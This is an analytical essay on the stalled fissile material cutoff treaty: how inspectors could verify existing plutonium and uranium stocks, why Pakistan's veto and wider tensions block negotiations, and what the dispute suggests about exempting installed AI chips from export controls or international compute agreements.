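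Under a treaty that excluded existing stocks, a state could add plutonium from a secret plant to its old stockpile, where inspectors would have no right to look. It would not need to hide the new material in a separate store.

A state could hide newly made plutonium in a stock that the treaty does not cover, but how much this matters depends on the state. Russia has enough spare plutonium that it would gain little by secretly making more. China, India and Pakistan would have more reason to cheat. Even so, a state would still have to separate the plutonium somewhere, and inspectors may detect the plant.

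Most proposed treaties that cover existing stocks would not solve the problem either. The 2009 draft by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, for example, leaves the reserve of material for weapons unrestricted and undeclared. Only a treaty that also covered that reserve would solve the problem, and only to the extent that the state's declaration was accurate.

### Dating plutonium

Inspectors can sometimes test a claim that plutonium is old. Nearly all plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.4 years. Fitzgerald and Inn, in *How Old Is It?*, call the build-up of americium an excellent chronometer. Freshly purified plutonium contains no americium, so the time since purification is:

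t = (14.4 years ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

Here R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom. (The formula ignores the much slower decay of americium itself. Correcting for that adds about two months to a result of 14.4 years.)

Suppose a treaty takes effect in 2030 and inspectors test some plutonium in 2040. If R is 0.27:

t = 20.8 × ln(1.27) ≈ 5 years

This plutonium was last purified in about 2035, five years after the ban began. If R were 1.62 instead, the plutonium would have been purified 20 years before the measurement, safely before the treaty.

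However, a recent date does not prove a violation, because chemically removing the americium from old plutonium resets R to zero. Weapon programmes have an innocent reason to do this, since americium makes old plutonium more radioactive and harder to handle. The plutonium dated to 2035 could be new, or it could have been made in the 1970s and recently cleaned.

An old date is better evidence, since new plutonium would not contain so much americium. A determined cheat could add americium from older material, but other decay products would probably then give conflicting ages. Dating can therefore more easily support a true claim that plutonium predates the treaty than prove a false one wrong. A treaty could help by requiring states to report each purification done after the treaty took effect, but this work would often take place in weapon factories.

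Another possible method works even after repurification. Chemistry can't separate plutonium isotopes from each other, so the share of plutonium-241 keeps falling however often the metal is repurified. An analyst who knew the original share could estimate when a reactor made the plutonium. But the original share depends on the reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it, and Russia treats the exact isotopic make-up of its weapon plutonium as secret.

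### Dating uranium

For HEU, the best measure of age is the decay of uranium-234 into thorium-230. Uranium-234 has a half-life of 245,500 years, so 30-year-old HEU contains only about 85 thorium-230 atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234. A laboratory can easily measure this ratio in a sample of a few millionths of a gram, but the particles on a swipe are far smaller.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculated that an HEU particle three thousandths of a millimetre wide, made in 1988, would contain at least 376,000 thorium atoms by 2020. The best instruments of 2008 needed between 50,000 and 200,000. A particle one-third as wide would have only about 14,000, too few to measure. The method is therefore useful for fairly large particles that are at least 20 or 30 years old. It would not help in Pakistan or India, which are still making HEU.

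Purifying uranium can remove its thorium, which resets this measurement too. Uranium dating is therefore best for checking that an old plant has not restarted, and would be of little help in sorting a mixed weapon reserve into legal and illegal HEU.

### Why nobody can check a baseline to the last kilogram

A treaty that limited the weapon stock would need a baseline declaration. Under a cutoff-only treaty, states might publish totals as a gesture of goodwill. Podvig and colleagues say these totals would be essentially unverifiable because the treaty would have no rules on past production.

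If the treaty did cover past production, a single total would not be enough. A state would have to show how it reached the figure:

material produced or bought − material used, lost, decayed or transferred = material that should remain

Inspectors would then compare the result with what they could measure. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa. It started with a detailed list of the material at each site, then went through the operating records of open and closed plants. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons, so it had no warheads to keep out of view.

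The two sides of such a calculation never match exactly. Material sticks in pipes, old instruments were imprecise, and even modern measurements of plutonium in waste can be 5% to 25% off. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for." They have no sure way to tell whether it comes from such losses and errors or from a hidden reserve.

Outside estimates are much less certain than a state's own accounts should be. Estimates of Russia's weapons plutonium could be off by 8 tonnes in either direction, which is about thirteen times Pakistan's entire plutonium stock. Inspectors with access to Russian records would face a smaller error. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda gives no margin of error for its American and British weapon stock estimates, which are based on official figures, although those figures will contain errors too.

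The table uses a 1% error only as an illustration. The true error could be larger, because mistakes build up over everything a state has ever produced, including material it no longer has.

| Weapon stock | Amount (tonnes) | Margin in outside estimates (tonnes) | 1% of the stock (kg) | Warheads that 1% could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, HEU | 672 | ±120 | 6,720 | 269 |
| United States, HEU | 361 | None given | 3,610 | 144 |
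| Russia, plutonium | 88 | ±8 | 880 | 220 |
| United States, plutonium | 38.4 | None given | 384 | 96 |
| China, plutonium | 2.9 | ±0.6 | 29 | 7 |
| Pakistan, plutonium | 0.62 | ±0.21 | 6 | 1 or 2 |

Even a very good Russian declaration could therefore fail to rule out a hidden reserve of about 200 warheads. This matters little while Russia has 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, but it would matter a great deal if the major powers cut their arsenals to a few hundred each. For Pakistan, the same percentage error would amount to only a warhead or two, so its demand for a full, verifiable account of missing material would be hardest to meet in the states it mainly has in mind.

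### Physical evidence of past production

Researchers are trying to reduce these errors with nuclear archaeology, which estimates past production from traces left in old plants. Neutrons change the isotopes in a reactor's graphite, so graphite samples can show how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that this method works without operating records. But some production reactors contain no graphite. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) explores another source of evidence, the radioactive waste left from reprocessing.

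Verification methods are less developed for uranium. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) says that no forensic method for verifying past enrichment is yet established. It proposes measuring the damage that uranium's radiation does to PTFE (Teflon) inside enrichment equipment. In laboratory tests, the researchers could detect the dose expected from making enough HEU for one weapon. If this worked in real plants, it could help reduce the largest uncertainty, which is plus or minus 120 tonnes in the estimate of Russia's HEU.

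All these methods work only if the old equipment or waste still exists. France is already dismantling its military plants, and other states may do the same before there is any treaty. They could keep sealed samples now at little cost, without promising to show them to anyone.

### Checking material in secret shapes

Inspectors can learn something useful about a weapon component without seeing it. The equipment that experts developed for the Trilateral Initiative shows only whether a closed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium has no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapon-grade material, and whether the amount exceeds an agreed minimum.

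The equipment measures gamma rays to find the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and counts neutrons to find the mass of plutonium-240. Together these give the total mass of plutonium. For example, 0.24 kg of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 means 4 kg of plutonium-239, or 4.24 kg in all. The computer keeps these numbers inside an information barrier, a sealed enclosure that shows inspectors only a green or red light for each question. Inspectors can then tag and seal the container so that they do not need to measure it again.

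Because the test uses a minimum, it can show that a state has put at least a certain amount in storage, but not exactly how much. If a thousand containers each pass a 2 kg test, they hold at least 2 tonnes, but they might hold 4. Knowing the minimum is fine for a promise to keep material out of weapons, but less useful for checking a baseline.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it might secretly record design information, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. A modern chip has millions of parts too small to check with X-rays. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a barrier built from about 500 simple components, each large enough to examine. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The device sends a beam of neutrons through an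 object and counts only those that arrive within time windows agreed in advance. It could tell plates of HEU from plates of depleted uranium that stood in for a fake.

This makes trust easier but does not guarantee it. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with the parts, and that they have not dealt with the detector, cables or power supply. They tested metal plates, not warheads.

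### Fuel for submarines

Naval HEU is easy to inspect while it sits in storage as plain metal or powder. It becomes harder to inspect once a state turns it into fuel, because navies keep their fuel designs secret. The core of a modern American attack submarine lasts for the life of the vessel and contains about 400 kg of uranium-235 by the International Panel on Fissile Materials' estimate, enough for about 17 warheads.

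The panel suggests following the uranium in stages:

1. The state tells the IAEA how much HEU it is withdrawing and for which vessel. The IAEA checks whether the amount is plausible, using public information about the ship's power and how often it refuels.
2. When the fuel is ready, inspectors measure the uranium in a closed container and compare it with the amount withdrawn.
3. If the navy agrees to a procedure, inspectors confirm that the fuel goes into the reactor.
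4. Years later, they check the spent fuel as it comes out.

The IAEA could not refuse a withdrawal. It could only warn the other parties that the request looked odd.

HEU is harder to measure than plutonium because it gives off too few neutrons by itself. Inspectors would have to fire neutrons into the container and record what came out. An American laboratory has measured uranium powder this way to within about 1%, but it knew the enrichment beforehand. For a complete reactor core, the panel had only computer simulations.

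The total amount of uranium should not reveal much about the fuel design. The United States has even published the usual enrichment, about 97%, of the uranium it made for its navy until 1992. Still, once the fuel was on board, the state could keep it out of inspectors' reach for thirty years or more. Inspectors could be fairly confident about the reserve in storage but less confident about the fuel at sea. The NPT already allows states without nuclear weapons to withdraw uranium from safeguards for submarines, so the IAEA needs some procedure like this anyway.

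### Focused or comprehensive inspection?

Governments have discussed two main ways to organise inspections, and a hybrid of the two. A focused approach would cover enrichment and reprocessing plants and the places that later handle their fissile material. A comprehensive approach would cover the whole fuel cycle, including ordinary power reactors. Pakistan prefers the comprehensive approach and says it involves no "crippling financial requirement".

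The costs below use the panel's 2008 figures for routine inspections, at $2,000 to $10,000 for each day an inspector works.

| Site | Inspector-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | 10 | $20,000–100,000 |
| Large enrichment plant | Up to 150 | $0.3–1.5 million |
| Large reprocessing plant, simplified method | 200 | $0.4–2 million |
| Large reprocessing plant, Japanese standard | Up to 1,000 | $2–10 million |

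The appendix to Kristensen and Korda lists 15 enrichment plants in nuclear-armed states other than North Korea. If there were also ten large reprocessing plants inspected by the simplified method, a focused approach would need about 4,250 inspector-days a year and cost $8–43 million. Equipment for each reprocessing plant would initially cost about another $20 million.

A comprehensive approach would also cover reactors. Even if none of the 454 power reactors operating worldwide in 2019 were already inspected, adding them would take only about 4,500 more inspection days and cost $9–45 million. The IAEA already inspects many of them, so the actual increase would be smaller. With reactors included, the whole programme would cost less than the $115 million that the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2007, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. These estimates exclude fuel factories,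 searches for hidden plants and any inspection of weapon material, and prices have risen since.

Pakistan seems to be right about cost. The standard that inspectors apply at reprocessing plants could affect the cost more than the choice of approach. Inspecting ten plants to the Japanese standard could take 10,000 days a year, more than all of the IAEA's inspections took in 2008.

The comprehensive approach would also provide better evidence of secret production. A hidden reprocessing plant needs spent fuel, and a hidden enrichment plant can save most of its work by starting with low-enriched uranium. If inspectors track both materials, a state that diverts them has to explain what is missing. Inspectors could also keep count of spent fuel from military reactors, which a state could otherwise store and extract plutonium from after leaving the treaty. This approach would require many more inspections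 in places that governments are used to keeping closed, which is probably a more serious obstacle than the cost.

### Which duties on stocks could inspectors check?

| Duty | How well inspectors could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep declared civilian material out of weapons | Well | Small losses at large reprocessing plants |
| Keep excess material out of weapons, once in ordinary form | Well | Few, apart from cost |
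| Eliminate an agreed amount | Well | Hiding the exact isotopic make-up |
| Keep excess weapon components out of weapons | Partly, perhaps well in time | Trust in the information barrier |
| Keep naval HEU out of weapons | Well in storage, partly as fuel | Secret fuel designs and decades at sea |
| Declare the whole weapon stock | Partly | Errors in old records |
| Keep the weapon stock below a fixed limit | Partly for large limits, hardly at all for small ones | Proving that nothing else exists |
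| Declare the material in each warhead | Hardly at all | No access to warheads in service |

The duties near the top of the table, which are roughly those in the 2009 draft, all concern material that a state has identified and agreed to show. The duties near the bottom would require inspectors to establish that a state has no more material than it declares, which is much harder in a country with a large and secret weapon programme.

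Pakistan's proposal for balanced reductions falls between the two. Inspectors could confirm that Russia had eliminated 30 tonnes of plutonium without knowing how much it had left, much as American monitors confirmed the dilution of Russian uranium. Podvig thinks the most important thing a treaty could contribute on existing stocks would be a way to verify such elimination under international control. But if the aim were for Russia and the United States to end up with equal stocks, each would have to trust the other's figure for its starting stock, and a 1% error could amount to enough material for hundreds of warheads.

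## Why have negotiations still not begun?

Pakistan has been the main obstacle to negotiations since 2009, because it refuses its consent in the Conference on Disarmament. Since 2014 it has said it will agree only to a mandate that names existing stocks. Pakistan's refusal explains the first years of the deadlock well but the present less well, because relations among the nuclear-weapon states are now so poor that talks might not start even if Pakistan gave way.

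### How one member can stop the talks

After the Conference adopted a programme of work on 29 May 2009, members still had to choose chairs for the working groups and agree on a timetable before negotiations could start. Like the programme itself, both decisions required consensus. Pakistan had allowed the programme to be adopted but would not agree to these further decisions. The programme expired at the end of the year, and Pakistan has not accepted another with a mandate to negotiate a cutoff.

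Blocking in this way takes very little effort, because members have to agree on the Conference's work anew every January. They have since closed the gap that Pakistan used in 2009. The 2025 decision on the Conference's work, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, set up the working bodies, named their coordinators and fixed their meeting times in a single text. But it did not give those bodies a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

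Under the Shannon mandate, a state that wants stocks covered has to persuade all the others to add them. If the mandate named stocks, as Pakistan demands, a state that wanted them left out would have to persuade Pakistan. Pakistan has told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it wants a treaty that "clearly stipulates stockpiles in its scope".

Members would still need consensus on the final text under either mandate, so the mandate's wording would mostly determine who was blamed if the talks collapsed. Pakistan and the nuclear-weapon states therefore have the same reason to refuse each other's wording.

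### Expert groups that could not negotiate

The General Assembly decides by vote, so Pakistan cannot stop it from setting up groups to study the treaty, and the Assembly has done so twice. In 2012 it created a group of governmental experts, which met in 2014 and 2015. The group's official title limits it to recommendations that could "contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty. India took part, but Pakistan did not.

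The experts did not agree on whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, and they again left the question open by endorsing the Shannon mandate as the best basis for talks. Pakistan had already said that this mandate was not enough.

The second group, a high-level preparatory group of 25 states, met in 2017 and 2018. It included all five nuclear-weapon states and one state outside the NPT, again India. According to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Fissile material cut-off treaty* (2025), a working paper by twelve states without nuclear weapons, the group produced a compendium of possible treaty elements and points for negotiators to consider. The group listed options on stocks but did not choose between them. It also said that talks should begin without delay.

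Both groups did useful technical work, and the second held informal meetings so that other UN members could contribute. But the only state then blocking the talks took part in neither group, and neither found an answer to its objection.

### Discussion inside the Conference

Pakistan has been willing to discuss the treaty, provided the discussions are not called negotiations. In 2018 the Conference set up five subsidiary bodies, and the Netherlands led the one that dealt with fissile material. That body considered general and technical aspects of a treaty and the value of further work on them. The Conference adopted the body's report, which required Pakistan's consent. The report did not settle whether a treaty should cover existing stocks.

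The Conference tried five subsidiary bodies again in 2022. Its annual report for that year does not mention them and gives little more than the session dates and the names of the presidents.

In 2024 members took until 13 June, nearly five months into the session, to agree on another set of bodies (decision CD/2390). These met on only five days that summer. Each held a general exchange of views and asked to continue the next year. None of the five had fissile material in its title, and the decision was made without prejudice to any delegation's "past, present or future position". It was even less specific about stocks than Shannon's report, which at least recorded the disagreement.

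The bodies resumed in 2025 with more time. Governments expected to discuss the treaty in the body on preventing nuclear war, which the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni coordinated. It held eight half-day meetings between February and July. In September, Thöni and the other coordinators told the Conference about their consultations on draft reports. The Conference had adopted the bodies' reports in 2024, but its annual report for 2025 mentions only the consultations on that year's drafts. Members made little progress. According to the annual report, they discussed areas of "possible convergence" about possible future work.

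Pakistan nevertheless counts 2018, 2022 and 2025 as years of progress, and credits the Conference's move away from the 2009 programme of work. By this standard, the Conference makes progress by giving every agenda item equal time without negotiating on any of them. That suits Pakistan and any other government that wants to be seen discussing disarmament without having to agree to it.

### Negotiating somewhere else

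States could avoid a veto by negotiating in a forum that does not allow one. In September 2010 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon held a high-level meeting to revive the Conference, and several frustrated states suggested moving the cutoff negotiations elsewhere if there was no progress in 2011. Crail reported that Pakistan, China and some developing countries opposed this.

Supporters of moving the talks out of the Conference were hesitant too. In January 2011 the American official Rose Gottemoeller warned the Conference that calls for another forum would grow louder the longer its deadlock lasted. Later that day she told reporters that talks inside the Conference remained the "absolute first priority". Mexico's ambassador proposed a deadline for a new programme of work. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon thought that members should avoid driving states to other arrangements, and suggested starting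 with an informal process inside the Conference.

That February, Australia and Japan tried something more modest, hosting expert talks on what a treaty should count as fissile material and as production, with a second round planned on verification. Pakistan could not prevent the talks, because the two governments were hosting them on their own, but it did not attend. China also stayed away, and its ambassador, Wang Qun, said that any conclusions would have no standing in the Conference. Diplomats who supported the talks hoped the absentees would eventually decide they were better off taking part.

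The nuclear test ban treaty gives some idea of what would happen if states bypassed the Conference. In 1996 India blocked the finished text there, and Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Pakistan voted in favour, so it has once supported getting round a single member. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the Conference had already negotiated the text. The treaty also cannot enter into force until certain named states have ratified it. By October 2025, Australia told the First Committee, 178 states had ratified it (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). Nine of the named states, including India and Pakistan, still had not.

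States negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under the General Assembly in 2017, bypassing the Conference on Disarmament. The treaty is in force and has about 75 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Pakistan cites the choice of forum among its reasons for rejecting it, and would presumably raise the same objection to a cutoff treaty negotiated outside the Conference.

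A cutoff negotiated elsewhere would therefore be easier to finish but probably less useful. If Pakistan and India stayed out, it would leave out two of the four states still making plutonium for weapons, and if China did too, it would leave out the nuclear-weapon state that a cutoff would limit soonest. The treaty might still be worth having as a legal commitment by the United States, Russia, Britain and France not to resume production, though none of them currently plans to do so.

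Leaving the Conference would also change who decides whether a treaty covers stocks. States could adopt majority voting in a new forum, and a majority might well vote to cover stocks. The nuclear-weapon states would then lose the veto that now protects their reserves. They could insist on consensus in the new forum, but Pakistan could then block talks there as well unless it were kept out. This probably helps explain why Britain, after sixteen years of deadlock, still told the First Committee in October 2025 that it wanted negotiations within the Conference.

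The five nuclear-weapon states could instead negotiate a cutoff among themselves, since the American and French drafts need only their ratifications to take effect. They are not close to doing so. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement by non-governmental groups, noted that no disarmament negotiations were under way between any of the five.

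### New supporters and another failed conference

Japan has led the most recent effort to revive interest, launching the Friends of FMCT in September 2024. The group's twelve members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. At its first ministerial meeting, in New York on 24 September 2025, Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, said that a cutoff would cap the number of nuclear weapons. A cutoff would come close to capping China's arsenal but would fall far short of capping Russia's.

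According to the United Nations transcript, speakers raised the scope of the treaty, including existing stocks, among other subjects. The group's members disagree about stocks. Brazil has proposed a protocol on them, while the three nuclear-weapon states in the group oppose limits on their weapon material. The members can work together because they all want talks to begin, and they do not have to agree on stocks first. But China, Russia, India and Pakistan do not belong to the group.

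In two 2025 working papers, governments tried to use the NPT to build pressure. In March the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative called the prospects for talks in the Conference dim. It asked every nuclear-weapon state without a production moratorium to declare one, which in practice means China. The paper that Britain co-sponsored in May asked the 2026 NPT review conference to reconfirm the Shannon mandate. That would have repeated what the parties agreed in 2000, when they hoped to conclude a treaty within five years, and again in 2010.

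The NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one to a decision. The main dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States insisted that the text criticize Iran, while Iran objected that it no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

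Viet then asked for agreement on how to strengthen the NPT's review process, a procedural matter, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too (Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026)). The review conference was the third in a row to fail. Diplomats had already weakened the text considerably to try to save it. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reported that the last version no longer contained a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START.

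An agreed document from the NPT review conference would have helped the cutoff treaty only a little, because India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the NPT. Pakistan had told the UN General Assembly's First Committee the previous October that no conclusion of a review conference binds it.

On 17 August 2026 Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament for the last weeks of the year's session. The presidency rotates among the members in alphabetical order, although Pakistan's Foreign Office said that it reflected the international community's trust in Pakistani diplomacy, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Pakistan could already block talks, and the presidency gave it no extra power to do so. But it put Pakistan in charge of negotiating the annual report and the matching General Assembly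 resolution, part of which Pakistan had voted against in 2025.

### What the votes show

The figures for 2025 come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). All are vote counts from the full General Assembly.

| Text | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
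| Decision to keep the cutoff treaty on the agenda, 2025 | 166 | 2 | 9 |
| Paragraph 16 of Myanmar's disarmament resolution, 2025 | 163 | 1 | 8 |
| Japan's disarmament resolution, 2025 | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| Japan's disarmament resolution, 3 December 2026 | 148 | 6 | 23 |

Pakistan had said that it would oppose paragraph 16 because of its position on a cutoff treaty, so the single vote against was presumably its own. Japan's resolutions deal with nuclear disarmament in general, so the votes on them are weaker evidence of states' views on a cutoff treaty. Pakistan objected to the calls for cutoff talks in the 2025 text, but other states had different objections. The United States, for example, abstained in the First Committee partly because of language on gender. Support for the resolution barely changed in 2026, despite the failed review conference.

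The states that spoke about stocks in 2025 did not all vote the same way. Cuba abstained on the agenda decision because it thought a ban on production alone would leave stocks uncontrolled and available for modernising arsenals. Egypt voted in favour but repeated that it wanted "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut-off treaty" (United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Large majorities for a cutoff therefore include governments that reject a treaty limited to banning production.

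Votes are also a poor guide to what a government would do in Geneva, because it risks almost nothing by supporting a resolution. In 2004 Pakistan voted for a cutoff resolution that the United States opposed, and five years later their positions had reversed.

### Is Pakistan's veto the whole explanation?

Pakistan's opposition almost entirely explains why negotiations did not begin in the years just after 2009. Every other member of the Conference on Disarmament had let a negotiating mandate through in May 2009. A year later, all the parties to the NPT, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that negotiations should begin immediately. The United States and Russia had just signed New START. If Pakistan had accepted the proposed chairs and timetable, a committee would almost certainly have met, though it might not have finished a treaty.

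Pakistan's veto does not explain why talks stalled in the decade before it, when states disagreed over outer space, disarmament and verification. China, Russia, the United States and the non-aligned states that raised those objections can still block talks, so one of them could do so even if Pakistan dropped its objection.

### Do other states shelter behind Pakistan?

It is hard to tell whether a government welcomes or regrets Pakistan's veto, because it will look the same in public either way. The best evidence comes from steps that would require some sacrifice. China could declare a production moratorium without Pakistan's permission but has not. It opposed talks outside the Conference and boycotted the Australian and Japanese ones, though it did take part in the UN's preparatory group. It also has more to gain from delay than it did in 2009, because it is expanding its arsenal and may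 soon run short of plutonium.

India's position is less clear. It has supported cutoff talks for decades while continuing to make plutonium, and because Pakistan refuses to negotiate, India has never had to choose between the two. Pakistan's refusal also allows Israel to stay quiet.

It would be unfair to include France or Britain in this group on production, because both stopped producing fissile material for weapons long ago and France wrote a complete draft treaty. On stocks, however, Pakistan's veto is convenient for all five nuclear-weapon states, because they can blame Pakistan for the deadlock without saying what they would offer on existing material. They could test Pakistan's sincerity by proposing a mandate that named civilian stocks, including India's. There is no public sign that they have, and India might well refuse.

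### Would a compromise on stocks be enough?

Pakistan's stated condition for talks concerns existing stocks, so a compromise on them would at least test whether the condition is sincere. But disagreement over stocks does not by itself prevent talks, since Egypt also wants stocks covered and has accepted mandates that left the question open. Pakistan, unlike Egypt, is willing to block negotiations, for reasons that have at least as much to do with India and Pakistan's own fissile material production as with the principle of covering stocks.

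The Conference is also deadlocked on subjects unrelated to fissile material. Pakistan says it would immediately start negotiating on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons and on keeping weapons out of outer space. Those talks have not begun either, and Pakistan accuses the cutoff's main supporters of blocking them. The accusation has some merit, since each group of members has an item that it wants and another that it will not allow. The Conference has not completed a treaty since the test ban.

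### The decline of arms control

Pakistan (2025) told the First Committee in October that the disarmament machinery was fundamentally sound, and blamed poor results on mistrust, renewed arms races and conflict. The United States gave a similar account a few days later but blamed China and Russia. Neither country mentioned its own part in the deadlock.

The general decline of arms control does not explain how the deadlock began. The Conference on Disarmament failed to start talks throughout the early 2000s, and Pakistan's refusal came during the most hopeful period for arms control in years. The decline is a much better reason to doubt that talks would succeed now. New START has expired without a replacement, and China and France are enlarging their arsenals. In 2024 the Conference's members could not even agree on which outside states could observe their meetings, and they invited only 22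 of the 39 that asked to take part.

The 2026 NPT review conference is useful evidence because Pakistan was not there to veto an agreement. The conference worked by consensus on a treaty that everyone present had joined, yet it still produced nothing. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have caused it to fail if Iran had not, since Russia wanted to delete text on North Korea and delegations were also arguing about Ukraine. *The NPT after New York* (European Leadership Network, 2026) describes hardening diplomatic positions, but also genuine commitment to the NPT among most members. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 review conference* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that the divisions remained.

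If Pakistan dropped its objection, a negotiating mandate would have perhaps an even chance of passing within a couple of years. China could again ask for work on outer space in return, and the United States, which says that the real obstacle to disarmament is Chinese and Russian behaviour, might refuse. Both governments had accepted that exchange in 2009, when only Pakistan's consent was missing.

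## What does the dispute suggest about exempting existing AI chips from controls?

Whether governments can safely exempt AI chips already in use depends on what the rule restricts and what it is meant to prevent. The world is adding computing power so fast that today's chips will probably be a small share of the total within two or three years. Exempting them from export controls, for example, therefore matters less each year. This reasoning fails if the rule stops production, and it is weak if the aim is to prevent anyone at all from training a dangerous AI system.

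AI chips are specialised processors, and developers use thousands of them together to train the largest AI models. Governments and researchers have discussed requiring owners to register their chips, requiring exported chips to confirm their location, having manufacturers build in limits on what a chip can do, and having states cap how many chips factories make. Any of these rules could cover every chip or, like a cutoff-only treaty, only those made after the rule takes effect.

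### What recent proposals say about installed chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would cover existing chips. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban AI training above a certain scale. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) States would register each cluster's location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

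Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop only at plants they could not monitor.

The 120-day deadline looks too short even by Scher and colleagues' estimates. They expect states to register the largest clusters on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year.

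They also answer the objection that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. In their view, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Other verification proposals track chips from the factory onward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes recording every transfer along the supply chain and inspecting chip plants, with inventory audits. These measures would help more with new chips than with chips that changed hands before anyone kept such records.

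American bills have the narrower aim of stopping companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced that May, would require a way of verifying a chip's location before anyone exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip already installed abroad would be exempt until it changed hands, and the bill would add no requirements for chips installed in the United States. However, the Commerce Department could check the location and ownership of chips already exported and keep a record of them, which would work somewhat like a baseline declaration for those chips.

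The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman points out that this version extends the main deadline from 180 days to a year and accepts periodic site audits as one way to comply (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It also leaves the record of exported chips optional. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, wants the record made compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. That seems right, regardless of the merits of the rest of the bill.

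Another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an assessment of possible security mechanisms and a report to Congress. In November 2026 lawmakers were still considering whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill.

They also disagreed about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

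Installed chips are hard to control partly because their owners may not cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, argues that location checks could use security features that chips already have, though these checks would be easier to fool than ones built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could decline to install the update.

### What writers on AI treaties take from nuclear arms control

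*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments verified the NPT and similar treaties, the American and Russian arms limits, and the nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed. The most notable was the early IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite those inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system.

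Baker concludes that states should start with a limited system for AI, provided it has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so Baker thinks states could agree to disclose the locations of data centres.

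Scher and colleagues cite treaties that dealt with existing weapons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their large warships and scrapped dozens of them. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet arms treaty, required data on the location of declared strategic arms.

The cutoff treaty is a less encouraging precedent than these examples. Baker's cases show that governments can extend a limited system once they have one. In the cutoff talks, governments put off the question of existing stocks in 1995, and they have neither settled it nor created a limited system. If a first agreement on chips exempted those already installed, negotiators would be wise to include a power to add them later without a new consensus among states.

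### Where the comparison holds

A production cap that exempted existing chips would favour the country with the most, as Pakistan says a cutoff would do in South Asia. *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Such a cap would therefore preserve an American lead of about seven to one. China could object to that lead much as the Soviet Union objected to the American lead in fissile material.

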